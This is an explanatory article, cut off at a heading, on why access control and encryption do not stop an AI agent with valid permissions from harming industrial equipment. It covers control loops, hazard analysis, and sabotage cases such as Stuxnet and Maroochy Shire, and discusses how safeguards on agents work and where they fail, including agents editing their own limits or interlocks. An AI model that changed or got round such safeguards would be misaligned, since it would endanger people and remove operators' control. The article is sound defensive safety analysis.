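# Why information security controls do not bound the physical actions of AI agents

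## From an agent's decision to a physical action

Information security controls, such as access control, encryption, network separation and logging, protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and information systems. They determine who may read data, change it or send a command, but not whether a permitted command is safe for the machine that carries it out.

The difference matters more as AI agents gain control of equipment. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose actions and carries them out through tools, such as a web search or a valve. The Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC, 2026) advises organisations to introduce agents step by step and keep them to low-risk tasks, but it also reports that such systems increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence. An agent with valid access to a machine can injure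 someone or wreck the machine even if no data leaks and no one breaks in.

### One command, from speech to spray

Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface*, connected a language model to an industrial machine that spray-coats bundles of wire. In one example, an operator tells the machine aloud to start the process at a speed 20% higher than before. Speech-recognition software converts the command to text and passes it to the model, together with a description of the functions the model may use.

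The model replies with two tool calls. A tool call is text that names a function and the values to give it. An ordinary program reads that text and runs the function. The first call raises the variable for application speed by 20 percent. The second writes "Apply Coating" into a variable that starts the machine's stored routines. Many agents repeat this step several times. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) describes the general pattern as a loop of perception, reasoning and action, in which the agent selects a tool and iterates until it reaches its goal.

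Both functions then contact the machine's programmable logic controller (PLC) over OPC UA, a communication standard that lets programs from different makers read and write a controller's variables. A PLC is an industrial computer that repeatedly reads sensors, runs its control program and commands actuators, which are devices such as motors, valves and heaters that turn a command into physical change. Factory software usually reaches equipment through PLCs, which, as *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains, collect data from the equipment and provide the interfaces through which other software can control it. In the coating machine, the PLC matches "Apply Coating" to a defined sequence and sends a job number to the robot's own controller. The motors in the robot's arm then move the applicator along the wire.

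Larger plants usually have one more link, supervisory software that lets operators watch and direct many controllers from a control room. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes two common kinds. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems cover spread-out assets such as pipelines and power grids, while distributed control systems run a single site such as a refinery. In one of the guide's examples, a control centre polls its field devices at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends them new target values as needed. An agent can give instructions to this software much as an operator does at a screen.

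### The control loop

Most such instructions never touch an actuator directly. They change a setpoint, the target value that a controller tries to hold, and leave the controller to work out the rest. A sensor measures some physical quantity, the controller subtracts the measurement from the setpoint, and it adjusts an actuator according to the difference:

error = setpoint − measurement

If a heater's setpoint is 60 °C and its sensor reads 52 °C, the error is 8 degrees. A simple controller that applies 5% of full power per degree of error runs the heater at 40%, then reduces the power as the temperature rises and the error shrinks. Real controllers often also account for how long the error has lasted and how fast it is changing, but the principle is the same. If an agent changes the setpoint to 90 °C while the sensor still reads 52 °C, the error jumps to 38 degrees and the heater goes to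 full power. The controller is still working correctly, because its function is to move the temperature toward whatever setpoint it is given.

A PLC runs this loop in scans. In each scan it reads its sensor inputs into memory, executes its program once and sends the results to the actuators. The changed process then produces new sensor readings for the next scan. According to NIST, the loops in a plant range from milliseconds to minutes. The agent does not have to keep pace with the equipment, because if it changes one number and stops, the PLC will keep using that number in every scan until someone or something changes it back.

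Control loops also affect one another, because the quantity that one loop controls can determine the setpoint of the next. Physical couplings spread a change further. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language-model agents change setpoints at a low-humidity air-handling plant in South Korea. The chilled-water setpoint there affects the temperature of the supply water, which affects the supply air, which affects the test chamber. Someone who checks only the chilled-water setpoint will not see its effect on the chamber.

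A command's effect depends on the process state, which is the physical condition of the equipment at that moment, such as its level, pressure, speed and position. A command to open an inlet valve has the same text whether the tank is empty or full, so inspecting the text alone cannot show whether the command will fill the tank or make it overflow.

Information about the process state returns through the same chain, from sensor to PLC to supervisory software to agent, and errors can enter along the way. One of the four dew-point sensors at the Korean plant reads high, and the operators disregard it. They also distrust the relative humidity sensors below about 5%, the range where the plant mostly runs. An agent without that local knowledge would treat these readings as accurate.

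Even a correct message from a lower layer may be weaker evidence than it seems. In the coating machine, the model writes its answer to the operator from the results of the two functions while the robot is still carrying out the job. It truthfully answers that it has raised the speed and started the process, but its evidence is two successful writes to a controller, which is weaker than inspecting the wire. The model can learn more, because Hofmann and colleagues also let it read each parameter's current value, minimum and maximum, as well as status and failure messages from the PLC.

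### Levels of a plant

Engineers commonly sort this equipment with the Purdue model, whose numbered levels run from the physical process to the company's offices. The table follows the version in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in December 2025 with other US agencies and counterparts in six countries.

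| Level | Equipment | Examples of AI at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, actuators and other field devices | The devices supply data for training predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers such as PLCs | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory software and operator screens for one process or line | Predictive models that look for early signs of faults |
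| 3 | Site-wide systems, such as production management and data archives | Models that predict maintenance needs or make recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business and enterprise networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows; joint analysis of plant and office data |

The levels matter for security because they show where to put barriers. NIST recommends firewall rules that allow connections only between neighbouring levels, so that an office computer at level 4 cannot communicate directly with a PLC at level 1.

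CISA and its partners place predictive machine learning at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where the models may work on data exported from the plant. That is probably a fair description of typical practice in late 2025, but in both the coating machine and the Korean plant, a language model's output reaches a level 1 controller and changes what the equipment does. The agencies foresaw AI that directly influences control, and they urge caution with it because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also warn that AI systems may be too slow for the strict timing of some processes.

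### Information technology and operational technology

Levels 0 to 3 make up operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment and processes. Levels 4 and 5 belong to information technology (IT), which manages data. The two increasingly share hardware, operating systems and networks, but a fault has different consequences in each. In NIST's comparison, an IT department can often tolerate a delay or reboot a faulty machine, and its main concern is delayed business operations. In OT, a late response or a reboot in the middle of a process may be unacceptable, and the main concerns include loss of life, environmental damage and loss of equipment. OT also stays in service for 10 to 15 years or longer, compared with three to five for IT, and many older devices lack encryption, error logging or even passwords.

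Security specialists describe what they protect, in both settings, with three properties:

- Confidentiality means that only authorised people and systems can see information. A chemical plant loses it when a competitor obtains its temperature and flow readings and can infer how it makes a product.
- Integrity means that nobody improperly alters or destroys information. A boiler's control system loses it when an intruder raises an alarm threshold, so that the boiler overheats and no alarm sounds.
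- Availability means that people and systems can get at information, and use it, when they need it. A pipeline's control room loses it when the link to a pumping station fails and the operators can no longer see the pressure or close a valve.

The relative importance of confidentiality, integrity and availability depends on the setting. NIST reproduces an example in which managers at a power plant assess the sensor data in their control system and find no potential impact from a loss of confidentiality, but a high potential impact from a loss of integrity or availability.

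CISA and its partners distinguish security from safety in their guidance. They use "security" to mean confidentiality, integrity and availability, while "safety" on its own always means functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a protective system acting correctly when it is needed. A sensor that detects a high level in a tank and shuts the inlet valve provides functional safety, and it must work even if the level gets that high only once in ten years. A thick tank wall also makes the plant safer, but it is not functional safety because it does not have to detect anything or act. The agencies say that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT.

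A protective system is designed to bring equipment to a safe state, a condition it can stay in without causing harm. Switching everything off is not always safe, because a hot reactor vessel may need its cooling pump to keep running.

Security can conflict with safety. A strict login procedure keeps unauthorized people from using an operator's screen, but it may also delay the operator in an emergency. NIST calls any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable.

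### A permitted command that goes wrong

Before they moved to the coating machine, Hofmann and colleagues tested five language models on a Siemens PLC with four parameters, including motor speed. Each model received 50 commands and carried out between 90% and 98% of them correctly. The most common mistake, which occurred nine times, was a wrong sign. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 increased the speed by 10 when told to reduce it by 10.

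The test system had given the model the PLC's address and permission to write to that variable. The PLC received the value the model chose. No secret leaked, no outsider altered the message, and the PLC stayed available. The error did no harm on a test bench and would do little on many real machines, but it would make a machine already near its top speed run even faster.

People make this kind of mistake too. NIST lists among the accidental threats to OT an operator who types 100 instead of 10 as a setpoint. Plants have long had ways to catch such slips, and a command from an agent can pass through the same safeguards, along with some newer ones. In the order in which the command reaches them, they are:

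1. Access control checks whether the sender has permission to give the command.
2. A command filter, which is software between the agent and the equipment, allows, changes or blocks the command.
3. Limits in the supervisory software or the PLC cap the commanded value, and rate limits cap how fast it may change or how often commands may arrive.
4. An interlock prevents an action, or forces a shutdown, when a physical condition requires it, no matter who gave the command.
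5. A safety instrumented system uses its own sensors, a safety PLC or relays, and final devices such as shut-off valves to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a set threshold.
6. Mechanical protection, such as a relief valve that opens at a certain pressure, acts without any software at all.

Which of these stops a permitted command that would do harm?

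## What information security controls check and what they leave unchecked

Access control and the other information security controls do not stop a harmful command if the sender has permission to give it. They check the sender, the message and its route, but the harm depends on what the equipment is doing when the command arrives and what it does afterwards.

### One command, two outcomes

Suppose a 10,000-litre tank holds 6,000 litres of water. It drains at 20 litres a second, and its inlet valve, which is shut, passes up to 60 litres a second when fully open. An AI agent with permission to operate the valve sends the command "open fully". Water now enters 40 litres a second faster than it leaves, and the tank has room for another 4,000 litres:

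time to overflow = free volume ÷ (inflow − outflow) = 4,000 ÷ (60 − 20) = 100 seconds

If the drain runs at 60 litres a second instead, inflow equals outflow and the level stays at 6,000 litres. The same command from the same agent to the same valve is now harmless, and no data leaks in either case.

The table shows how six common information security controls would handle the command.

| Control | Information it uses | What it settles | What it leaves out |
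|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | A password, key or certificate | Whether the sender really is this agent | What the agent is about to do |
| Authorisation | The sender's identity or role, the valve and the requested action | Whether the policy lets this agent open this valve | The water level and the flow rates |
| Encryption | The message and a secret key | Who can read the message and, in most modern forms, whether anyone has altered it | Whether the message is a sensible one |
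| Network separation | The message's source, destination and protocol | Whether the message may cross from one network to another | What the valve does next |
| Data-loss prevention | The content of outgoing messages and files | Whether sensitive information is leaving | Commands that contain no secrets |
| Logging | A record of each event | Nothing at the time, though people and software can search the record later | Everything that nobody chose to record |

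All six controls give the same result whether the drain runs at 20 litres a second or at 60, because none of them checks the drain rate. They are still worth using. CISA and its partners recommend access control, encryption and logging for AI in plants, along with data-loss prevention on the prompts and outputs of AI systems. Data-loss prevention could catch an agent sending the plant's drawings to an outside address, but it would not catch the command "open fully", which contains no confidential data. Some industrial firewalls read the commands that pass through them and can block all changes to a controller, but an agent whose job is to operate the valve needs an exception to that rule.

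Authorisation comes closest to a safety check because it is the only one of the six that normally judges the action itself. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and Wang, 2026) compares the main languages for writing authorisation policies. Systems using these languages test whether a policy permits a request, which usually consists of a subject (who is asking), an action, a resource (what the action applies to) and some attributes of the environment. In practice, requests often include few or no environment attributes.

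*AI Security* (Kolhe, 2026), an article about agents that control physical systems, shows the contents of a token, a digital pass that software presents with a request. The token names a technician, the maintenance agent acting for that technician, the system that will accept the token, the permitted action ("actuator:write") and an expiry time. It contains nothing about the condition of the machine. Kolhe recommends that such tokens last between 5 and 60 minutes, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen one. But the tank overflows in 100 seconds, a third of the shortest recommended lifetime, and a token's expiry does not close a valve that is already open. *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (2026) describes the same problem in heavy machinery, where an excavator keeps dumping its load after the operator has closed the dumping area.

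### Why a cleverer checker is not enough

It might seem that a sufficiently capable AI model could read the command and recognise the danger. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, prove that it cannot, if the text of the command is all it receives. Take one command and two states of a machine, and suppose that the command is safe in one state and unsafe in the other. The checker gets identical input both times. If it always gives the same answer to the same input, it is wrong once. Guessing does not help either. If the checker allows the command with probability q, it is right with probability q in the safe state and 1 − q in the unsafe state, so the number of correct answers it can expect across the two is

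q + (1 − q) = 1

An authorisation system that checks only the sender, the valve and the action cannot distinguish the two cases either, because all three are the same in both.

Taukoor and colleagues then tested four fairly small language models on 15 such pairs, drawn from a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. In one pair, the command is to open the mixing tank's inlet valve, which the model should allow when the tank is 50% full and deny when it is 96% full. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both cases correctly.

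From the text alone, none of the models could reliably tell the two cases apart. One model allowed every command and was right 34% of the time. Another denied every command and was right 66% of the time, but only because 33 of the 50 test cases were unsafe. Giving the models the safety rules did not fix this. With the machine's current readings added, the four models got 13, 11, 4 and 0 of the 15 pairs right. A simple program that applied the rules to the readings got all 15 right, because the same rules had determined the right answers.

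This is a small test, and the researchers wrote most of the rules themselves. They sent no commands to real or simulated equipment, and the readings they supplied were always complete, correct and current. A stronger model would probably score higher when given the readings, but without them no model can exceed the proven limit.

Even current sensor readings are not enough to establish whether a command is safe. Opening the inlet valve of a half-full tank is safe at that moment, but the tank will overflow if water enters faster than it leaves and nothing closes the valve in time. A check therefore needs to predict what the process will do next. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes a language-model agent running a laboratory machine that coats mirrors with thin layers of material. The control software checks every command against the permission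 level of the agent's key, but it has no model of the coating process, so a recipe can pass every check and still produce a poor mirror. A chemical reactor with the same kind of checks would have the same gap, and the consequences could be worse than a spoiled mirror.

### Combined commands, late alarms and lasting damage

Two commands can be harmful together even if each is harmless alone. Suppose the tank from the earlier example contains 6,000 litres, with the drain running at 20 litres a second and the inlet shut. Opening the inlet to 20 litres a second is harmless, because the drain keeps up. Closing the drain is also harmless, because nothing is coming in. If the agent does both, the tank gains 20 litres a second and overflows in 200 seconds.

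Two commands may each be safe in the starting state, but the first may make the second unsafe. A check that compares each command with the starting state will pass both, while a check that reads the state again before the second command may catch the problem. For this reason, *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), which studies agents that write programs for robot arms, judges whole sequences of actions. It counts a sequence as unsafe if injury, damage or another unsafe outcome occurs at any step, even if the sequence ends well.

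Small changes can add up in the same way. If a rule limits each change of a heater's setpoint to 2 °C, an agent can still raise it by 20 °C in ten steps. The Korean air-handling plant from the previous section guards against this. Joo and Kim report that its software limits the size of each step, the total change per hour and the cumulative change, and enforces a waiting time between changes.

Detection may also be slower than the process. Suppose the tank has a high-level alarm at 8,000 litres. If the agent opens the valve fully while the drain removes 20 litres a second, the water reaches that level in 50 seconds. But if the control room receives a reading only once every 60 seconds, the alarm may not sound until 110 seconds after the command, when the tank has been overflowing for 10 seconds. Security monitoring would probably take longer still, because it is designed to detect signs of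 intrusion, and a known agent using its normal permissions is not an obvious one.

Restoring a backup, which is how many organisations recover from an attack on their data, may be of little use after physical damage. A backup can restore a PLC's program, setpoints and records, but it cannot put spilled acid back in a tank, repair a burnt-out motor or undo an injury. NIST warns that safety and security incidents can have longer-lasting effects than other kinds. It also advises plants to consider how hard it may be to get original replacement parts, which matters because their equipment stays in service so long.

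### Accidents as failures of control

Security controls leave so much unchecked partly for historical reasons. Cybersecurity developed around software, and according to Fleming's textbook chapter *Introduction to STPA‐Sec*, it has mostly focused on pure IT systems rather than systems that can change the physical world. Safety engineering developed separately, around machines. Nancy Leveson and William Young, who worked together at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, have argued that both fields should treat losses as a problem of control.

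Their argument rests on Leveson's model of accidents, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Older models treat an accident as the result of a chain of failures, in which one faulty part or human error causes the next failure, and engineers prevent it by breaking the chain. This works well for simple machines, but it fits the tank badly. The tank overflowed even though every component worked. The network delivered the command, the PLC carried it out and the valve opened as designed.

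In STAMP, an accident happens because the system does not enforce a safety constraint. For the tank, the constraint is that the volume must stay below 10,000 litres. STAMP arranges everything that could enforce this constraint into levels, from company managers through operators, agents and PLCs down to the valve. Each level controls the one below by sending it commands and receiving feedback. An authorisation system is also part of this structure, but it enforces the constraint that only permitted senders may operate the valve, and nothing in the example enforces the constraint on volume.

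Every controller, human or automatic, also relies on a model of the process it controls. A human operator's model is a mental picture, while an AI agent's is whatever its training and current readings imply about the tank. Many accidents happen when the model differs from the real process, for instance when an agent acts as if the drain were running at 60 litres a second but it is running at 20. The cause may be a broken sensor, an old reading or a false reading from an intruder, as in the Stuxnet sabotage of an Iranian nuclear plant.

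Leveson's method for analysing hazards, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), puts this model to use. The analysts first list the losses they cannot accept and the hazards that could lead to them. They draw the control structure and look for control actions that could be unsafe, and then work out how each of those might come about. STPA recognises four ways in which a control action can be unsafe:

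1. A controller gives a command that creates a hazard. The agent opens the inlet when the tank is almost full.
2. A controller fails to give a command that the process needs. The agent leaves the inlet open as the water nears the top.
3. The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. The agent starts filling the tank before a worker has closed the maintenance hatch.
4. The action stops too soon or goes on too long. The agent means to fill the tank for 60 seconds, which would bring it to 8,400 litres, but keeps the valve open for 120.

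Authorisation can only respond to requests. An agent that fails to close a valve makes no request, so authorisation cannot prevent the failure.

STPA-Sec, the security version of STPA, follows the same steps but includes deliberate actions among the possible causes. The tank's level reading might be too low because a float has stuck or because an intruder has changed the number. Without knowing which is more likely, the analysts can see that a separate high-level switch that shuts the inlet by itself would help with both. Starting from the losses also means they do not have to predict every possible attacker, although they still have to consider attacks later.

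STPA's developers, who have an obvious interest in the method, report that it finds the scenarios that older techniques such as fault trees find, as well as many in which no component fails. They accept that no analysis of this kind can be proved complete. STPA also only identifies the constraints that a plant needs, so somebody must still build the switches that enforce them.

### Is a harmful command a failure of integrity?

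A security specialist might reply that information security already covers the tank, because integrity is one of its three basic properties and a command that floods a building is not sound.

In some cases this is right. The overflow results from a loss of integrity if an intruder changes "open 10%" to "open 100%" before the command reaches the PLC, or plants a false level reading that causes the agent to open the valve. Digital signatures and stricter access rules might prevent both.

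But integrity controls protect a command only from alteration, so a command that was wrong when it was issued can still pass them. In the bench test, GPT-5 raised a motor's speed instead of lowering it, and a digital signature on that command would have been valid. Similarly, the dew-point sensor at the Korean plant reads high, so its readings can arrive unaltered and still be false.

Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company, propose EBL-Core, a specification that ties each permission to one exact action, so that nobody can change the action after approval or use the permission twice. They tested it on a financial transfer. In each of 100 trials, 32 attempts to use the same permission arrived at once, and exactly one succeeded. EBL-Core protects well against tampering and duplication, but the researchers state that it does not establish that the evidence behind a decision is true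 or that the result will be correct. It would deliver an approved "open fully" command to the tank once and unaltered, even though the command would make the tank overflow.

A broader definition of integrity could include whether a command is right for the process. The overflow would then count as an integrity failure, but signatures and access rules would not provide this kind of integrity. Something would still have to measure the water and work out what the valve will do.

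### Can authorisation serve as the safety control?

A more ambitious reply is that authorisation can take the state of the process into account. The OpenID Foundation, which writes standards for digital identity, makes this case in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025). The paper argues that when an agent manages a city's water network, authorisation becomes part of the system's safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough to run. The agent's permission would include limits on reservoir levels and pressure, and decisions outside those limits would go to a human operator.

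Kolhe takes up the same idea and calls authorisation "the architecture that prevents explosions". Kolhe leads product strategy for AI agents at Okta, which sells identity-management software, and the version of the article on Okta's website ends with a list of products meant to solve the problem. This commercial interest is a reason to look closely at what the products would need to do, though it does not make the idea wrong.

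Authorisation can, in principle, include a check on the water level. In guidance for US federal agencies, Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) describe attribute-based access control, which grants or refuses a request according to attributes of the sender, the object and the operation and, in some cases, conditions in the environment. These conditions can include time, location or temperature, and an engineer could add the tank's water level.

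To keep the tank from overflowing, though, the authorisation system would need a good deal more than one extra number:

- It would need the level, the inflow and the outflow, from sensors with known errors. If the level gauge can be wrong by 500 litres, the tank may have only 3,500 litres of free space, and the time to overflow falls from 100 seconds to 87.5.
- It would need a way to predict what the command will do. A rule that only compares the present level with a maximum would let the agent open the valve at 6,000 litres.
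- It would need to keep checking after it had granted permission. Suppose the drain is running at 60 litres a second when the agent opens the valve, and a blockage later cuts the drain to 20. The permission was correct when the system gave it, and the tank overflows 100 seconds after the blockage.
- It would need a safe response when any of this information is missing. Authorisation systems normally refuse a request when in doubt. If the tank is filling and the request is to open the drain, refusing it could cause the overflow.

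The quality of the readings matters as much as having them. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a literature review by the founder of a technology company, illustrates this with a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres a second. The robot travels 0.3 metres during its 0.25-second reaction time and another 0.45 metres while braking at 1.6 metres per second squared. With a safety margin of 0.2 metres, it needs 0.95 metres of clear floor. If a pallet blocks its view and it can be sure of only 0.8 metres, it should not go ahead. A system that relies on an out-of-date map showing plenty of space may authorise the move anyway. The review therefore argues that such a system must check whether its picture of the world is reliable before it checks the action, and should allow an action only if it would be safe in every state consistent with the evidence.

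In *TwinGridShield* (2026), a language-model agent proposes commands for a power grid but has no credentials to operate the equipment. Software first checks that each command is on a fixed list and that its values are in range. It then simulates the command on a copy of the grid's current state and releases it only if the calculated power flow stays within set limits. The safety comes from this calculation, which is a model of the physical process, although the whole procedure can fairly be called authorisation. The guarantee covers only what the model predicts, so an error in the model or in the readings could still let a harmful command through.

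Sending the difficult cases to a human also has problems. The operator of the tank would have less than 100 seconds to understand the request and act on it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* warns, in its discussion of fast-acting agents, that people who receive too many approval requests begin to accept them without proper review.

A permission system can include safety limits, as the identity companies say, and for slow processes with good sensors this may be a useful extra layer. But a system is doing the job of a functional safety system if it measures the process reliably, predicts its behaviour, keeps monitoring it and moves the equipment to a safe state when something goes wrong. It should then have to meet the same design and testing standards. Okta says its software can express a rule such as a maximum pressure, but the article does not explain where the pressure reading would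 come from or what would happen if it were wrong.

### What information security still contributes

Information security does limit physical harm in one direct way, by keeping an agent away from equipment. An agent that can read the tank's level but has no permission to operate the valve cannot use the valve to overflow the tank. CISA and its partners recommend going further where possible, with designs in which the plant sends data to the AI system but the AI system has no standing connection back into the plant. These measures restrict which machines an agent can affect, but an agent that runs equipment must be allowed to operate some machines, and the measures do not restrict what it can do with those.

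Security controls also keep unauthorized people from giving commands. Even in a plant with excellent physical limits, intruders could halt production by opening and closing valves within those limits. Kolhe cites the 2025 cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which stopped its factories for five weeks and cost £1.9 billion.

Logs help after an incident if investigators can tell who did what. CISA and its partners advise plants to record an AI system's actions under an identity separate from those of human users and other machines. If the agent and the night-shift operator share an account, the log may record that someone opened the inlet valve at 3:14 but not which of them did.

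The safeguards closer to the equipment also need protection. A check that compares a command with the tank's level depends on an accurate level reading, so Taukoor and colleagues require the system to validate both the source of each reading and its current value. A limit on the valve's opening does little good if the agent can edit it, and the same is true of alarm thresholds, interlock settings and the program in a safety PLC. An agent that operates the tank should have no permission to change any of these, and ordinary access control can enforce that rule without any information about the water.

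NIST notes that plants have traditionally kept safety systems fully independent of ordinary control systems, but that some designs now combine the two or put them on the same network. A capable attacker who broke into the control system of a plant with such a design might also reach the safety system, and could then create a dangerous condition and disable the equipment meant to stop it.

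## Stuxnet and other sabotage through control systems

Stuxnet, malicious software that came to light in 2010, was an attempt at something like this. Its target was Natanz, a uranium enrichment plant in Iran, and its makers built one version to turn the plant's protective system against the machines it was there to protect. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, reconstructed the attack from the software itself and from photographs and television footage of the plant. Langner, a consultant on the security of control systems, divides it into three layers:

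- The information technology layer consists of computers and networks, through which the software spreads.
- The control system layer consists of industrial controllers, where the software manipulates the process without stopping it.
- The physical layer consists of valves, motors and other equipment, where the damage happens.

A cyberattack on equipment, unlike most cyberattacks, needs a physical weakness to exploit. At Natanz, this was the centrifuge rotor. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas inside the rotor, a thin cylinder. The stress on the rotor's wall rises with its speed and with the gas pressure, so too much of either can break it.

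### Overpressure and overspeed

Iran's centrifuges followed a European design from around 1970 and often broke even without sabotage. The plant could tolerate these failures because its Cascade Protection System used valves to cut off any centrifuge that began to vibrate, so engineers could replace it while production continued. Cutting off several centrifuges in the same group raised the gas pressure in the rest, so each group also had an exhaust valve that opened when the pressure passed a threshold.

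Stuxnet's makers designed the early version to raise the pressure in the centrifuges by using the protection system's own valves to trap gas inside while the exhaust valves stayed shut. Each exhaust valve had its own pressure controller, but a data link connected it to the main controllers, so it was not an independent safeguard. Langner concludes, with some uncertainty, that the attackers used this link to stop the exhaust valves from opening. A relief valve that opens by gas pressure alone has no data link for attackers to use.

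The operators would have had little chance of noticing an overpressure attack, because their screens would have shown readings recorded during normal operation. Alarms that relied on software would have received the same recording. The plant's ordinary control program would have kept running, but it would have received false measurements and had no effect on the valves. In the terms of Leveson's accident model, every controller in the plant, human or automatic, would have had an incorrect model of the process.

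In 2009 the attackers switched to a version that drove the rotors too fast, or took them through speeds at which they vibrate and may crack. Langner says this version, unlike the earlier one, did not replay recorded readings, although many accounts of Stuxnet say it did. It did not need to, because rotor speed hardly changes in normal operation and any display of the speed would have kept showing its last value. False readings could not have hidden the sound of the rotors slowing down and speeding up again, which staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard if they had taken off their ear protection.

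The later version also left alone the Cascade Protection System, which the early version was meant to misuse. If rotors cracked, the system would have limited the damage by isolating those centrifuges and releasing the excess pressure. Langner takes this as evidence that the attackers wanted to avoid a catastrophe. In his view, they wanted centrifuges to wear out early and Iran's engineers to blame their own machines. He estimates that well over half the development cost went into hiding the attack.

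Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) report in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that Stuxnet also disabled some protective functions by switching off warnings and safety controls in the motor drives, which set the rotors' speed.

### Damage without disclosure

Rotor damage at Natanz would have come from false measurements and from valves and motors operating incorrectly. In security terms, this was a loss of integrity. It did not require any information to leave the plant, so keeping the plant's data secret would not have prevented the damaging gas pressure.

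Iran voluntarily disclosed much about the plant. Its state television broadcast film of the control room, and Langner could make out piping, valves and pressure sensors on the screens. The broadcasts gave away useful details but did not damage any centrifuges. To cause damage, someone had to turn such details into commands and get those commands to the controllers.

### How many centrifuges broke?

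Albright and colleagues, at the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. That is more than a tenth of the 8,692 that the plant had installed at its peak. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit the plant, put normal breakage at up to 10% a year. Even if all 8,692 had been running, that rate gives

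8,692 × 0.10 ÷ 4 ≈ 217 centrifuges in three months

so a loss of 1,000 over a few months would be well above normal. The inspectors' report of February 2010 also implied that Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in one part of the plant. A cascade is a linked set of 164 centrifuges, so this affected 1,804 machines, though a disconnected centrifuge is not necessarily a broken one.

Albright and colleagues call Stuxnet a reasonable explanation for the centrifuge failures but do not conclude that it caused them. A batch of badly made centrifuges could also have failed together. Iran's president at the time, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, acknowledged that software had caused problems, but only for "a limited number" of centrifuges. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose during the same months, although it stayed far below what the machines should have produced.

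Langner is more cautious about the damage and writes that the actual outcome is unclear. Nobody has published how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and the problems that inspectors recorded in 2009 could have had another cause. The software is good evidence of what its makers intended, but the figure of 1,000 is inferred from the timing and the number of machines replaced, and is not a count of what Stuxnet destroyed.

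### Sewage, electricity, water and heat

The physical results of other attacks are more clearly documented. The table compares four of them, with the three kinds of site in the Polish attack listed separately.

| Case | What the attackers made the equipment do | Physical result | Missing safeguard | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maroochy Shire, Australia, early 2000 | Stop pumps and silence alarms | 800,000 litres of raw sewage spilled | Any security defences; alarms out of an intruder's reach | Manual pumping, but not enough |
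| Ukrainian grid, December 2015 | Open circuit breakers | About 225,000 customers lost power for hours | Strong login checks on remote access | Crews who closed the breakers by hand |
| Norwegian dam, April 2025 | Open a valve fully | About 500 extra litres a second for four hours | Probably a strong password | The size of the riverbed |
| Polish wind and solar farms, December 2025 | Disable communication and control devices | Grid operators lost contact with at least 30 sites | Changed factory passwords; a second login check | Generation that continued without the link |
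| Smaller Polish heat and power plant, December 2025 | Stop controllers | A turbine and a water treatment system shut down briefly | A changed factory password; separation between network users | Quick operators with backups |
| Larger Polish heat and power plant, December 2025 | Nothing, because the attack failed | None | A second login check | Security software that blocked the attack |

Vitek Boden attacked the sewerage control system in Maroochy Shire. He had supervised its installation for a contractor, resigned and then failed to get a job with the council. *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, by Abrams and Weiss, describes a network of 142 pumping stations that took instructions by radio. Boden used stolen equipment to send them his own instructions. Pumps did not run when they should have, and alarms did not reach the central computer.

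The council sent workers to run the pumps by hand, but they could not keep up. On 26 March 2000, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), sewage overflowed, polluted more than 500 metres of open drain in a residential area and ran into a tidal canal. The council spent A$176,000 on repairs, clean-up, monitoring and extra security, and the contractor reportedly spent more than A$500,000. The spill of 800,000 litres equalled about 33 minutes of sewage at the shire's average of 35 million litres a day.

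Most of the harm came from pumps that stayed off, an unsafe control action that STPA describes as a missing command. A float switch that started each pump at a high level, regardless of radio commands, would probably have prevented much of it, provided nobody could disable the switch by radio. The alarms also needed to be independent of the radio, since Boden silenced them at four stations on his last night.

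The court record in Queensland Judgments lists Boden's convictions on 26 counts of using a restricted computer to cause detriment or damage, and on other counts including serious environmental harm and stealing. He received a two-year prison sentence. In May 2002 the Court of Appeal set aside six of the convictions but left the sentence unchanged, and the High Court refused a further appeal in 2003.

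On 23 December 2015, intruders with remote access to three regional electricity companies in Ukraine opened circuit breakers and cut off power to about 225,000 customers, according to ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems. Crews drove to the substations and restored power within hours by operating the equipment manually. Manual operation had failed in Maroochy Shire, perhaps because pumps have to keep up with the inflow, whereas a breaker stays closed once someone closes it.

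On 7 April 2025, intruders fully opened a valve at a small dam in Bremanger, in western Norway. The head of Norway's police security service later blamed Russian hackers. The valve released about 500 litres a second more than usual for four hours before anyone stopped it:

500 litres per second × 14,400 seconds = 7.2 million litres

That is nine times the volume of the Maroochy Shire spill, but nobody was hurt and the water did no reported damage. The water was clean, and the Norwegian trade magazine *Energiteknikk* reported that the riverbed could carry up to 20,000 litres a second. Nothing in the control system made the outcome harmless, and the same command at a dam above a narrow channel with people in it could have killed someone.

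### The Polish attacks

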